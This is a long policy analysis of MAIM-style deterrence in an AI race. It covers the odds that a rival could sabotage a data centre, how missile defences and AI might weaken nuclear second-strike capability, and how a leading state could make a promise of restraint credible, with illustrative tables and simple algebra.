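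It might be more practical to protect the weights from every thief and leave the buildings exposed to missiles. The rival could still destroy the data centres, and the dangerous software would be less likely to spread. But a rival that could neither steal a model nor disrupt it would have no option less violent than a missile strike. A defender of MAIM, replying beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggested that stealing weights is a form of maiming, because it narrows the gap between the two countries without destroying anything. Delaney (2025), in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, likewise observes that stopping short of SL5 keeps cyberattacks effective and so makes physical attacks less likely. Hendrycks's line is therefore sensible for physical defences but doubtful for software, and a state that wants to avoid missile strikes cannot simply give up on the software side.

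### A chain of four links

To stop a project by sabotage, the rival has to detect it, judge it dangerous, decide to act, and cause a lasting delay. The chance of all four is the product of their probabilities, each assuming that the earlier steps have succeeded. The table gives illustrative figures for an exposed data centre and a hardened one, during and after construction.

| | Detect | Judge dangerous | Decide to act | Cause lasting delay | All four |
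|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exposed site** | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 17% |
| **Hardened site, under construction** | 90% | 90% | 80% | 50% | 32% |
| **Hardened site, finished** | 80% | 90% | 60% | 10% | 4% |

Each probability in the top row is at least 50 per cent, but their product is only about one in six. Even if each link were 90 per cent reliable, sabotage would succeed only 66 per cent of the time. For sabotage to succeed 90 per cent of the time, each link would have to be more than 97 per cent reliable.

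The lower rows show that a finished fortified site is about four times safer than an exposed one, but the construction period is almost twice as dangerous as leaving the site exposed. Construction attracts attention and gives the rival a deadline for attacking.

A rival may get more than one attempt. Four independent attempts, each with a 17 per cent chance of success, would give it a 52 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The attempts are unlikely to be independent, though, because a government that misreads a project will probably still misread it months later.

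#### Detecting and judging

Large data centres are easy to find, but seeing one doesn't reveal what the AI inside can do. Wildeford and Delaney note that AI development has no equivalent of an unmistakable missile launch. A leading state could advance in small steps, none of them large enough to justify an attack. Rendall and colleagues point out that states can count planes and missiles, while tests of AI capabilities are imprecise and often misleading.

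Abecassis judges MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence. The rival must be unable to reach its goal without crossing the red line. The deterring state must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly, and it must have a believable ability and will to respond. The threatened harm must exceed the expected gain, and the rival must weigh harms against gains when it decides what to do. He considers the red lines MAIM's greatest weakness. A recursion comes so late that a slow response might arrive after the project had succeeded. An earlier line is hard to define, because a model that improves at ordinary programming also becomes more useful for AI research. Even developers have trouble predicting a model's abilities, and they often find ways to improve it after training.

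Events have strengthened this objection. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of AI speeding up its own development may already be visible, given how much AI engineering now depends on AI coding agents. If the red line is full automation, a rival has to judge how much human involvement is left, and that could shrink slightly every month.

Abecassis also finds the proposal circular. Its supporters say the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections, but that threat isn't very believable until inspections let a state know when a rival has crossed the line. A state could avoid this problem by threatening something other than the suspect project, such as harmless AI projects or assets unrelated to AI, though this would look a lot like blackmail.

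Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. They also argue that red lines need not be exact, because governments can start with a rough line and clarify it through talks. If talks fail, they say, a government can use mild sabotage to signal that its rival has gone too far.

That last suggestion conflicts with their claim that MAIM works even if nobody can identify the saboteur. An anonymous attack may delay a project, but the victim can't learn a foreign government's limits from what might have been an accident or the work of criminals. A saboteur who wants to send a message has to claim responsibility, at least privately, and then worry about retaliation.

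Abecassis would move the line back to something easier to see, such as making advanced chips or gathering huge numbers of them in one place. This would leave a wide margin for error, but it would also mean forestalling advanced AI altogether and giving up some of its benefits for a time, which is a much larger demand than stopping a recursion.

#### Deciding to act

A country can try to deter sabotage of its data centres by threatening to retaliate. The American nuclear posture review of 2018 stated that the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney cite this as a reason to expect China to hesitate before attacking an American data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja use similar statements by American generals for the opposite purpose, to show that vague threats can work. They note that nobody has taken down the American power grid,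 even though nobody knows exactly which attacks would provoke retaliation.

The grid may have survived for other reasons, but if deterrence protected it, the example counts against MAIM. A threat strong enough to stop China from attacking the grid might also stop it from attacking data centres, and MAIM depends on China being willing to attack them.

Current norms add to the hesitation, because governments treat AI training as legitimate business and missile strikes on civilian buildings as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change once officials understand the stakes, and they say mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right, but nuclear norms developed after the world had seen what the bomb could do, while MAIM needs governments to change their minds before anyone has built superintelligence.

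Leaders' beliefs about AI may decide the matter. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises in which participants recommended American responses to the arrival of AGI. Those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. The participants were advising Washington, so the exercises are weak evidence about Beijing, but they suggest that the third link in the chain depends heavily on the second.

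#### Causing a delay that lasts

Abecassis doubts that sabotage can do much more than slow a project. Developers who notice interference can restore an earlier copy of their model and continue. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached. In tabletop exercises about the race to superintelligence, the American and Chinese teams often secretly sabotaged each other, and both continued more slowly. Abecassis had not yet seen an exercise in which cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development, though he admits the sample is small.

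Hendrycks and Khoja think the industry is more fragile than this. Its largest sites are hard to hide or bury, and they argue that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

Whether a delay matters depends on the size of the lead. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. A six-month setback for American developers would have erased that lead if Chinese developers had kept working at full speed. If both countries had sabotaged each other equally, the gap would have stayed the same. Both would have gained some time for safety research, but no protection from each other.

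### Whether likely failure would deter anyone

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, that halting one's own programme is about as bad as having a rival destroy it, because the programme is lost either way. By this reasoning, a government might as well try even if it knows its project could fail.

A little algebra shows how demanding this makes the threat. Let G be the value of success compared with stopping, K the cost of the attempt, and m the chance that sabotage defeats it. Trying is worth (1 − m)G − K on average, so the threat deters only if

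m > 1 − K/G.

If a successful AI project is worth 100 and attempting it costs 20, sabotage has to work more than 80 per cent of the time to deter the attempt. If the attempt costs only 5, the threshold rises to 95 per cent. A larger prize also raises the threshold. The people who fear superintelligence most also assume the largest prize, so deterrence by denial is hardest to achieve on their assumptions. A 17 per cent chance of stopping an exposed data centre is far below the threshold.

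A state could make up for unreliable sabotage by adding punishment. If successful sabotage comes with further harm H to the target, the condition becomes

m > (G − K)/(G + H).

With G at 100, K at 20 and H at 100, the threshold falls from 80 per cent to 40 per cent. With H at 400, it falls to 16 per cent, and even the weak chain in the table would be just enough. But harm on that scale means attacks on the rest of the country. Abecassis also concludes that MAIM would probably have to turn from denial to punishment to be potent enough, and that punishment carries a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation.

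Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat can be useful even if it fails to stop a determined rival. A state that expects others to sabotage a recursion may choose safer methods instead. This is probably their best reply, since a modest threat can influence how a state develops AI even if it cannot make the state stop. They add that the rival would have to spend heavily on hardening, leaving less for research. That benefit fits badly with the rest of the scheme, whose stability depends on rivals not hardening.

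RAND's commentators also object that threatening to sabotage another country's research is "unilateral and coercive", and they worry about premature attacks based on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja consider the threat a form of self-defence against a bid for total power. They argue that premature attacks are a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that agreed steps and better information would reduce it. They are partly right, since frightened states may well consider sabotage whether or not anyone writes a theory of it. But a doctrine that justifies attacks could make them more frequent. One of the commentators prefers to rely on mutual restraint and resilience, as Mazarr proposes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

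### Estimates of an attack

Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument, assuming that the United States is in the lead and China is the saboteur. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that its attacks will set American AI back by at least six months. If they do, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three will happen.

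On the same figures, the chance that China's attacks cause a serious delay is 42 per cent, and the chance that they do so and the United States refuses to back down is about 17 per cent. He doesn't calculate the ratio, but for every three cases in which sabotage leads to restraint, there would be two in which it leads to a confrontation between nuclear powers.

These are one researcher's judgements, and the steps affect one another. Delaney notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects a fierce American response. China might soften that response by offering to limit its own AI too, since sabotaging American projects while racing ahead at home would be very provocative.

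Burdette and Demelash (2025) are less worried. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, they work through three scenarios and conclude that the probability of preventive war is low in absolute terms. Delaney's higher figure doesn't contradict this, because he also counts cyberattacks and covert sabotage, and sabotage could be fairly common even if open war stayed rare.

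They also find that a preventive attack is more likely to come from a state preserving a monopoly on AGI than from one trying to prevent a monopoly. This is a problem for the usual account of MAIM, in which the weaker country attacks the leader. If the leader is more likely to attack, the country that is behind takes a greater risk by leaving its data centres exposed. China might then see a call for mutual vulnerability as a request to stay within reach of American weapons while the United States finished building AGI.

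The newsletter Import AI says the research raises the question of whether experts should teach policymakers how powerful AI might become, if those who believe it are more likely to start a war. Keeping governments ignorant would be a poor solution, since they could also lose control of AI by accident. But MAIM works only if governments take superintelligence seriously enough to attack over it, so making the deterrent more credible also increases the danger if it fails.

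### Opposite instructions for the same buildings

Delaney shows that a government preferring mutual sabotage to an American race for superintelligence would do nearly the opposite of one preferring the race.

| | To make mutual sabotage work | To pursue an American lead |
|---|---|---|
| **Data centres** | Build in remote places and stop short of the top level of cybersecurity | Harden early and prepare to spread training across sites |
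| **China's beliefs** | Make China more aware of the risks of a race | Persuade China that America does not plan to crush it |
| **Threats** | Prepare ways to halt a rival's project | Promise severe retaliation for sabotage |

Wildeford and Delaney describe a bolder version of the right-hand column, in which the United States would also make it hard for rivals to tell how far its AI had progressed. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without firm agreement on red lines. The secrecy seems hard to defend, because it would undermine any effort to persuade China that American intentions were limited and make a rival more likely to attack a harmless project.

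The idea of threatening to retaliate for sabotage is older than MAIM. Hatz reports a 2022 proposal by Baum and colleagues that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each credibly threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. Both schemes borrow from nuclear deterrence, but MAIM relies on the fear of sabotage to stop states from building superintelligence, and the 2022 proposal would deter that sabotage. If the threat of retaliation worked perfectly, the threat of sabotage could no longer stop a state from building superintelligence.

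The American security experts who contributed to Gekker and colleagues' agenda ranked a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage of AI as its most important item. Most of the relevant assets belong to private companies, and Washington has not said what it would do if a foreign state attacked them. Gekker and colleagues fear that adversaries will take this silence as permission. They suggest responses such as sanctions and diplomatic penalties, which are much milder than the massive retaliation that Wildeford and Delaney consider.

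They also see a danger in the government publicly naming certain AI assets as strategic, because doing so tells adversaries what is worth attacking and may reveal that it considers those assets poorly protected. They would therefore split the strategy into a detailed, mostly classified document to guide officials on how to respond to different kinds of attack, and a short public statement that promises consequences without giving an exact list. The government would also have to decide in advance how to act when it knew who was responsible for an attack but could not prove it publicly.

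This should work reasonably well against a thief, who needs to know only that stealing will be costly. It does less for a rival that fears American dominance, because such a rival wants to know whether it could still stop a dangerous project. Under MAIM, the United States would display the vulnerability that Gekker and colleagues would keep quiet about.

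## When better defences weaken the nuclear balance

The 1972 limits on missile defence left most American and Soviet cities open to nuclear attack, and MAIM's idea of leaving data centres exposed is based on them. Both governments hoped this bargain would also slow the arms race. Some analysts think advanced AI could undo the bargain.

The bargain depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. If both sides have it, neither can start a nuclear war without suffering devastation in return. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that countries protect this capability in different ways. The United States spreads its weapons among hardened silos, submarines and bombers, while Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and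 China also drive missiles around on large trucks, which American voters would probably not accept on their own roads.

As long as nuclear retaliation remains likely, wealth and technology give a country only limited influence over a nuclear-armed rival. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but Washington can't force Moscow to give way on anything Russian leaders would risk nuclear war over. Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that American nuclear weapons also failed to keep Russia out of Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten the existence of the United States. They conclude that a country that lost the race to AGI would lose much of its power to fight abroad but could still deter an invasion of its own territory, provided its nuclear deterrent still worked.

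An attacker could try to remove that deterrent by destroying the weapons, cutting them off from the leaders who command them, or shooting down the missiles launched in retaliation. The effects of these methods add up, so missile defences far too weak to stop a full attack can still help a state that strikes first.

### Who gains from an imperfect shield

Suppose one country has a shield that stops 80 per cent of incoming missiles, and its rival has 100 launchers, each with one single-warhead missile. If the country with the shield strikes first and has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, about five survive, and about one missile gets through. If the rival fires first, it can launch all 100.

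| | Missiles launched at the shield's owner | Get through without the shield | Get through with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Owner strikes first** | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| **Rival strikes first** | 100 | 100 | 20 |

The shield stops 80 missiles when its owner is attacked first, but only four when its owner strikes first and the rival retaliates. Yet the 20 that get through in the first case would still ruin the country, whereas a reckless government might accept the risk of the one that gets through in the second. The shield therefore helps an attacker far more than a victim, so the rival has reason to see it as preparation for a first strike even if the owner wants only to be safe.

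Averages show only part of the shield's effect. Without the shield, the chance that no launcher survives is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent. With the shield, each launcher has only a 1 per cent chance of landing a warhead, and the chance that no warhead lands rises to about 37 per cent. A strike that destroyed each launcher with 99 per cent probability would give the same 37 per cent without a shield. In either case, the attacker would still be more likely than not to lose at least one city. To be 90 per cent sure of losing none, it would need both the shield and a strike that was about 99.5 per cent reliable against every launcher.

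How much this matters depends on how much damage a government considers unacceptable. Winter-Levy describes two schools of thought. Most academics hold that a few surviving warheads are enough to deter, so reducing the enemy's arsenal achieves nothing and frightens the enemy. American policy has long followed the other school, known as damage limitation, which holds that losing 20 cities is far worse than losing two. A Chinese planner who knows this cannot assume that five surviving missiles would be enough to deter the United States.

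The calculation also assumes that launchers survive or fail independently, but they share command networks and can fail together. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the attacker disables the whole command system, leaving the surviving launchers unable to fire. The average number of usable launchers falls only from 5 to 4.5, but the chance of no retaliation at all rises from 0.6 per cent to about 10.5 per cent.

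States prepare for attacks that could destroy their leadership. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to launch missiles if the Soviet leadership appeared to be gone.

Shared failures can hurt the attacker too. A strike may be 99 per cent reliable and still carry a 5 per cent chance that the rival notices it coming and fires all 100 of its missiles. The attacker cannot measure that chance in advance, because nobody can rehearse a surprise attack on a real enemy.

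### What the 1972 treaty allowed

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty banned any defence of a country's whole territory. It let each side protect two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors in each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one area per country.

These exceptions fit the arithmetic. Interceptors around silos help missiles survive a first strike, which strengthens a country's ability to retaliate without protecting its cities from the other side's retaliation. Interceptors around a capital can help leaders live long enough to order a response, and 100 interceptors could not blunt a large arsenal.

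The treaty also included rules meant to make defensive equipment easy to recognise. New early-warning radars had to be on the edge of a country and face outwards, so that they could detect an attack but would be poorly placed to guide interceptors over the interior. The treaty banned interceptors based in space, at sea, in the air or on mobile land launchers. Each side monitored the other with its own satellites and similar means, and both promised not to interfere with this monitoring or hide anything from it.

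Either party could leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, arguing that the treaty kept America from defending itself against terrorists and "rogue" states (White House, 2001). The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. Ronald Reagan had earlier tried to ease the fear of an American missile shield by offering to share it with Moscow.

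A shield built for Bush's purpose, stopping a handful of North Korean missiles, could also weaken a large nuclear power's deterrent, because it is about the right size to stop the few Russian or Chinese missiles that might survive an American first strike. Govind Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, notes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. If misses were independent, firing eight interceptors at each of five surviving missiles would give each missile less than a 1 per cent chance of getting through.

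If each of the five missiles also released nine convincing decoys, however, the 44 interceptors would face 50 objects, and about half of the real warheads would get through. Russia and China therefore have a cheap way to counter current American missile defences, as long as the interceptors can't tell decoys from warheads.

### Golden Dome

The goals of Golden Dome, the current American missile defence programme, have varied in scope. President Trump's executive order of January 2025 called for a defence against missiles from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". According to Space War, a military news site, the 2026 National Defense Strategy refers to defeating "large missile barrages". But in September 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said its priority was defending against an attack by a rogue state or a "coercive decapitation" strike, a surprise attack on the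 country's leaders.

Guetlein plans to finish a first stage by 2028, mostly by connecting existing systems, and a second stage with newer technology by 2035, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). Twelve contractors have passed ground tests for space-based interceptors, which the 1972 treaty would have banned. Flight tests are due to start in 2027.

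Protecting leaders from a surprise attack should be fairly reassuring, since it preserves the ability to retaliate, much as the interceptors the treaty allowed around a capital did. Interceptors in orbit are less reassuring because they pass over the whole Earth and can defend any American city.

CBO, the budget office of the US Congress, estimates that a system matching the executive order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, whereas Guetlein expects to spend $185 billion over ten. CBO's version would need 7,800 satellites to stop up to ten long-range missiles launched at about the same time. CBO found that a full Russian or Chinese attack would overwhelm the system, and that its strategic effects "hinge on an adversary's perception of the defense's capability" (quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*). Ten missiles is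 a small part of either country's arsenal, but twice the number that survive in the example.

Golden Dome may shrink. The administration asked for about $17 billion for 2027, mostly outside the regular budget. In November 2026 the Republican-led Senate Appropriations Committee offered $9.4 billion in its draft bill, according to its summary, *Defense, 2027*. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* that the committee said relying on one-off funding "threatens" the programme's success. The programme's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said the same week that work was continuing with money from 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

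These delays give Russian and Chinese planners little reassurance. New weapons take years to build, so they have to prepare for the shield America might have in 2035. The Pentagon also refused to brief even CBO on the design, and a foreign government that knows less than CBO will probably assume a shield closer to the one in the executive order than to the one in Guetlein's speech.

### Could AI make a disarming strike possible?

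Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that AI will let any state disarm a major nuclear power, chiefly because submarines are so hard to find. An attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean for vessels so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. Seawater blocks radar, and only low-frequency sound travels far through it. AI might combine faint clues from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that scan the surface for wakes. But underwater drones have limited endurance, and a defender can confuse the search by playing submarine recordings through underwater loudspeakers. One missed submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads, which would outweigh any success against the 100 launchers in the example.

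Missiles on trucks are more vulnerable. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so an AI system could learn to recognise them from photographs and greatly reduce the area an attacker needs to bombard. But the owner can take simple countermeasures, such as hanging netting over roads, building dummy trucks, and moving the real ones at night or under cloud. None of this requires AI as good as the rival's.

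AI could also help interceptors tell warheads from decoys, but it would need reliable data on what the decoys look like. Rivals can withhold that data or corrupt it by behaving misleadingly in missile tests they know others are watching.

Winter-Levy is least certain about cyberattacks on command networks. An attacker might delay retaliation long enough to destroy more weapons, but it can't test its malware on the real network without risking discovery, which could start a war. Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, has doubts about a disarming strike partly because of the same obstacle to testing.

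Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks the main obstacle to missile defence has been cost, not physics. He uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of an extra weapon with the price of countering it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, the attacker can add missiles for less than the defender must spend to stop them. If AI reduced the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival still paid $1 million per missile, the defender would have the cost advantage.

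Pimpale expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s, because so much of the work is engineering, testing and paperwork. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost over $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand. He argues that with such savings, the leading country could afford radar satellites to find submarines and mobile launchers, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and about 100,000 interceptors in space.

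He also thinks the most feasible attack would be a surprise one in peacetime, when Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons and most of their submarines in port. The attacker would then have to find only the few submarines at sea. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, and he estimates that this might reduce the deaths from millions to tens of thousands, making the attack easier for a government to consider.

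His cost figures support a weaker conclusion than he draws. At the two rocket companies he examines, research and administration account for between half and 70 per cent of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, the companies would also have to cut what they spend on manufacturing, launches and materials by about two thirds to four fifths. Cheaper components and mass production would help. But his example needs a hundredfold saving, because a tenfold saving would only bring his $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile.

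CBO estimates that each satellite in a system of orbiting interceptors would cost $22 million and last five years, so keeping 100,000 in orbit would cost $440 billion a year. At a tenth of that price per satellite, the total would be $44 billion a year, which the United States could afford. But CBO's design needs 780 satellites for each missile it can stop. If that ratio holds for a larger system, the United States would have to spend $1.7 billion on satellites for every missile the rival adds, even at the lower price.

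The shield is much cheaper if its owner strikes first. If the strike destroys 95 per cent of launchers on the ground, each extra launcher adds on average only a twentieth of a surviving missile, and the cost of countering it falls from $1.7 billion to about $86 million, plus the cost of the weapons used in the strike. Pimpale's scheme is therefore implausible as pure defence but could become affordable as part of an attack, which is what a rival would fear.

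The dispute is partly about speed. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress becomes military advantage with how fast threatened states adapt. If those states adapt more slowly, a window of vulnerability opens. During parts of the 1960s to 1980s, the US Navy could track Soviet submarines quite well because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. It could never track them well enough for a disarming strike. Pimpale estimates that a country with a large enough AI lead could be ready to carry out a disarming strike in two to five years.

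A rival would see 100,000 interceptors going into orbit and have time to respond, but it might not notice if an AI system suddenly became much better at finding launchers in satellite images America already had. That advance could leave the rival's launchers temporarily vulnerable without warning, although it would do little to expose its submarines. AI may automate engineering sooner than Pimpale assumes, but factories and test flights would still take time, as he acknowledges. Therefore, unless AI progress is extremely fast, a reliable disarming strike against Russia or China looks unlikely over the next decade.

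Even a president with the technology might not trust it. Lalwani imagines an official telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to risk American cities on a claim nobody could test. The United States also held back in the 1940s, when it alone had the bomb. But Chinese leaders don't know who will be president in 2035, and they have to decide what to build long before then.

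### How a frightened state might respond

A state that doubts its nuclear weapons would survive an attack is more tempted to use them first. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) found such doubts in several countries in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing wrote in 2018 that China and Russia increasingly feared American technology for tracking mobile launchers. A 2024 report from an American nuclear weapons laboratory argued for putting American missiles on trucks because of the growing threat to submarines.

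The most obvious response is to build more warheads. Pakistan has worked on missiles that carry several, partly because India has improved its missile defences. In the earlier example, putting five warheads on each missile would let five warheads get through the shield after a first strike instead of one, without any new launchers. It would also make each launcher a more valuable target. A larger arsenal creates more opportunities for accidents because there are more weapons to move, maintain and guard. The other side may also respond by building more weapons of its own.

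Launch on warning means firing when sensors report an attack, before the enemy's warheads land. The United States and Russia already have this option, and American officials think China may be moving towards it. A retired Chinese officer has said that China can "carry out a nuclear retaliation before the enemy's nuclear weapons land". Launching early keeps missiles from being destroyed in their silos, but it also means a false alarm could trigger a nuclear strike. In 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated warning system malfunctioned and reported American missiles that did not exist. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be false.

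Leaders may have less time for such doubts in future. A missile takes roughly 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, but Pimpale notes that one fired from a submarine on a low path could cover 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes. He thinks leaders need at least 15 minutes to assess a warning and order a response. When India fired a cruise missile at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres in May 2025, Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether it carried a nuclear warhead, according to an adviser to the prime minister cited by Su and colleagues.

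AI might give leaders more time by analysing sensor data faster. But it has very few past nuclear crises to learn from, and hurried officials may accept its conclusions without checking them. Su and colleagues found no direct evidence that AI has yet driven the spread of launch on warning.

A government that fears losing its leaders could let more people order a launch. Goldstein and Salib suggest that the United States, where the president alone has this authority, might do so if AI-guided drones made assassination easier. If each person with launch authority had a one in 1,000 chance each year of starting a nuclear war through error or madness, the risk over 20 years would be about 2 per cent with one such person and 18 per cent with ten acting independently. Requiring two officers to agree would reduce the risk but would also make retaliation slower and less certain, which is what the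 government was trying to avoid.

Automatic retaliation does not depend on anyone surviving an attack to order it. Goldstein and Salib describe a system that would launch unless someone sent it a coded message at regular intervals. A broken cable or a software fault could then trigger a launch just as an enemy attack would, and no one would be there to question it, as Stanislav Petrov questioned a false missile warning in 1983. Presidents Xi and Biden agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but a government that expected to lose its deterrent might abandon that principle. The most extreme option Goldstein and Salib consider is a hidden stockpile large enough to wreck the world's climate if its owner set it off. Missile defences could not stop it because the bombs would not need to be launched.

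Quieter submarines, decoys and better-protected communications are safer ways to preserve the ability to retaliate, and several are cheap. But even some modest measures carry risks. Mobile launchers crash more often when they drive faster, and a mistaken order is harder to correct when a submarine has cut its radio traffic to avoid detection.

The weaker state could also seek a treaty limiting satellites, interceptors or the computing power used for weapons research. Such a treaty could protect the leading country too, although Pimpale argues that only the weaker one would gain and doubts that the leader would sign. If the leading country's shield pushes a rival into automatic retaliation, a malfunction would probably send missiles at the leading country's cities, and a shield that let through 20 missiles out of 100 would not save them.

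## Promising restraint while gaining overwhelming power

A leading country that won't limit its own weapons can still try to calm its rivals by promising never to use them in ways that endanger a rival's survival. Patell and Guest call this strategy restraint, and they examine how the United States could make the promise believable. In the hardest case they consider, rivals are certain that the United States will gain a decisive strategic advantage, and it has to persuade them beforehand that it won't abuse it. Restraint would let the United States continue developing AI and keep that advantage, while agreements to keep rival countries level or to forgo superintelligence would prevent the advantage from arising.

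Strong states tend to struggle to make promises of restraint believable. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that greater power makes a state's threats more credible and its assurances less so, and that a powerful state therefore needs a reputation for restraint. Pauly, in *The Art of Coercion*, reports that strong states get their way through coercion only a third of the time. He argues that coercion often fails because targets expect punishment even if they comply, and he examines this problem in efforts to stop nuclear programmes in South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran.

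### Why the promise weakens as the state grows stronger

As a country grows more powerful, its gains from breaking a promise may outgrow any penalty it accepted when it was weaker. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. For example, the United States could hand over a deposit worth a tenth of its annual output, which it would lose if it attacked. If AI then made its economy ten times larger, the same deposit would be worth only a hundredth of its annual output. Similarly, a country's good behavior while others can punish it is little evidence of how it would behave once they can't.

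In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney sees promising restraint while gaining overwhelming power as an especially severe commitment problem, because by definition nobody could force a country with a decisive strategic advantage to keep its earlier promises.

Intentions can also change, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. An election may bring in a government with different aims, and a leader who never wanted dominance may start to want it once it is within reach. No official has ever held power on this scale, so rivals have no record to judge by and may assume the worst. Delaney hopes that much better lie detection could one day show whether leaders mean to keep their treaties. It would expose a president who was bluffing, but rivals still wouldn't know what a sincere president would want in five years or who would come next.

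### What an aggressive state would pay

States often back their words with a costly signal, an action whose costs would supposedly deter an insincere state from copying it. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) described two kinds. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) added two more by considering when the state incurs the costs and whether its later conduct changes them.

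| Kind of signal | When the state pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sunk costs** | Now | No | Mobilising troops |
| **Installment costs** | Later | No | Running a nuclear base abroad for years |
| **Tying hands** | Later | Yes, the state pays only if it breaks its word | A public promise |
| **Reducible costs** | Now | Yes, the state recovers the cost if it keeps its word | Bomb shelters that reduce losses in a war it has threatened |

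Most of these examples show a willingness to fight, but Patell and Guest use a simple game to adapt them to show a willingness not to fight. State A is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and only A knows whether it is restrained or aggressive. After A sends its signal, state B either attacks or waits. If B waits, A gains its advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

An example with hypothetical payoffs illustrates how the signals differ. Peace is worth 0 to each side, and war is worth −10. If A exploited its advantage, it would gain 100 if it were aggressive and nothing if it were restrained, and B would lose 50 in either case.

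Suppose A tries to signal restraint by spending money it can never get back, and B will attack unless A spends it. A restrained A would spend up to 10 to avoid a war that would cost it 10. An aggressive A would spend up to 110, because it would avoid the same war and later collect 100. An aggressive A would therefore match any payment a restrained A was willing to make. Paying in installments has the same flaw, since A owes them whether or not it attacks. It may be even less convincing, because A could stop paying once it was dominant.

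Tying hands works differently because the penalty falls only on a state that breaks its promise. If the penalty is 30, an aggressive A still comes out 70 ahead by exploiting its advantage, so B should ignore the promise. If the penalty is at least 100, A has nothing to gain and leaves B alone. Both kinds of state would make the promise, so B still can't tell whether A is aggressive, but it no longer needs to. A restrained A loses nothing because it never incurs the penalty.

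In this game, a penalty of 99 is as useless as one of 30, because B knows exactly what an aggressive state would gain. Real governments are less sure of each other's gains. If B thought A's gain was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 200, it would expect a penalty of 30 to restrain A in 15 per cent of cases and a penalty of 100 to do so in half of them. Partial penalties therefore have some value, which supports Patell and Guest's advice to combine measures that would each be too weak alone.

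In a variation on the game, an aggressive A counts leaving its advantage unused as a loss, because B could catch up. If that loss is at least 10 and the penalty is at least 110, A does no better by promising than by fighting at once. Only a restrained state would then have a reason to promise, so B could treat a refusal as a warning. In practice, a peaceful government might also refuse because it feared incurring such a large penalty by mistake.

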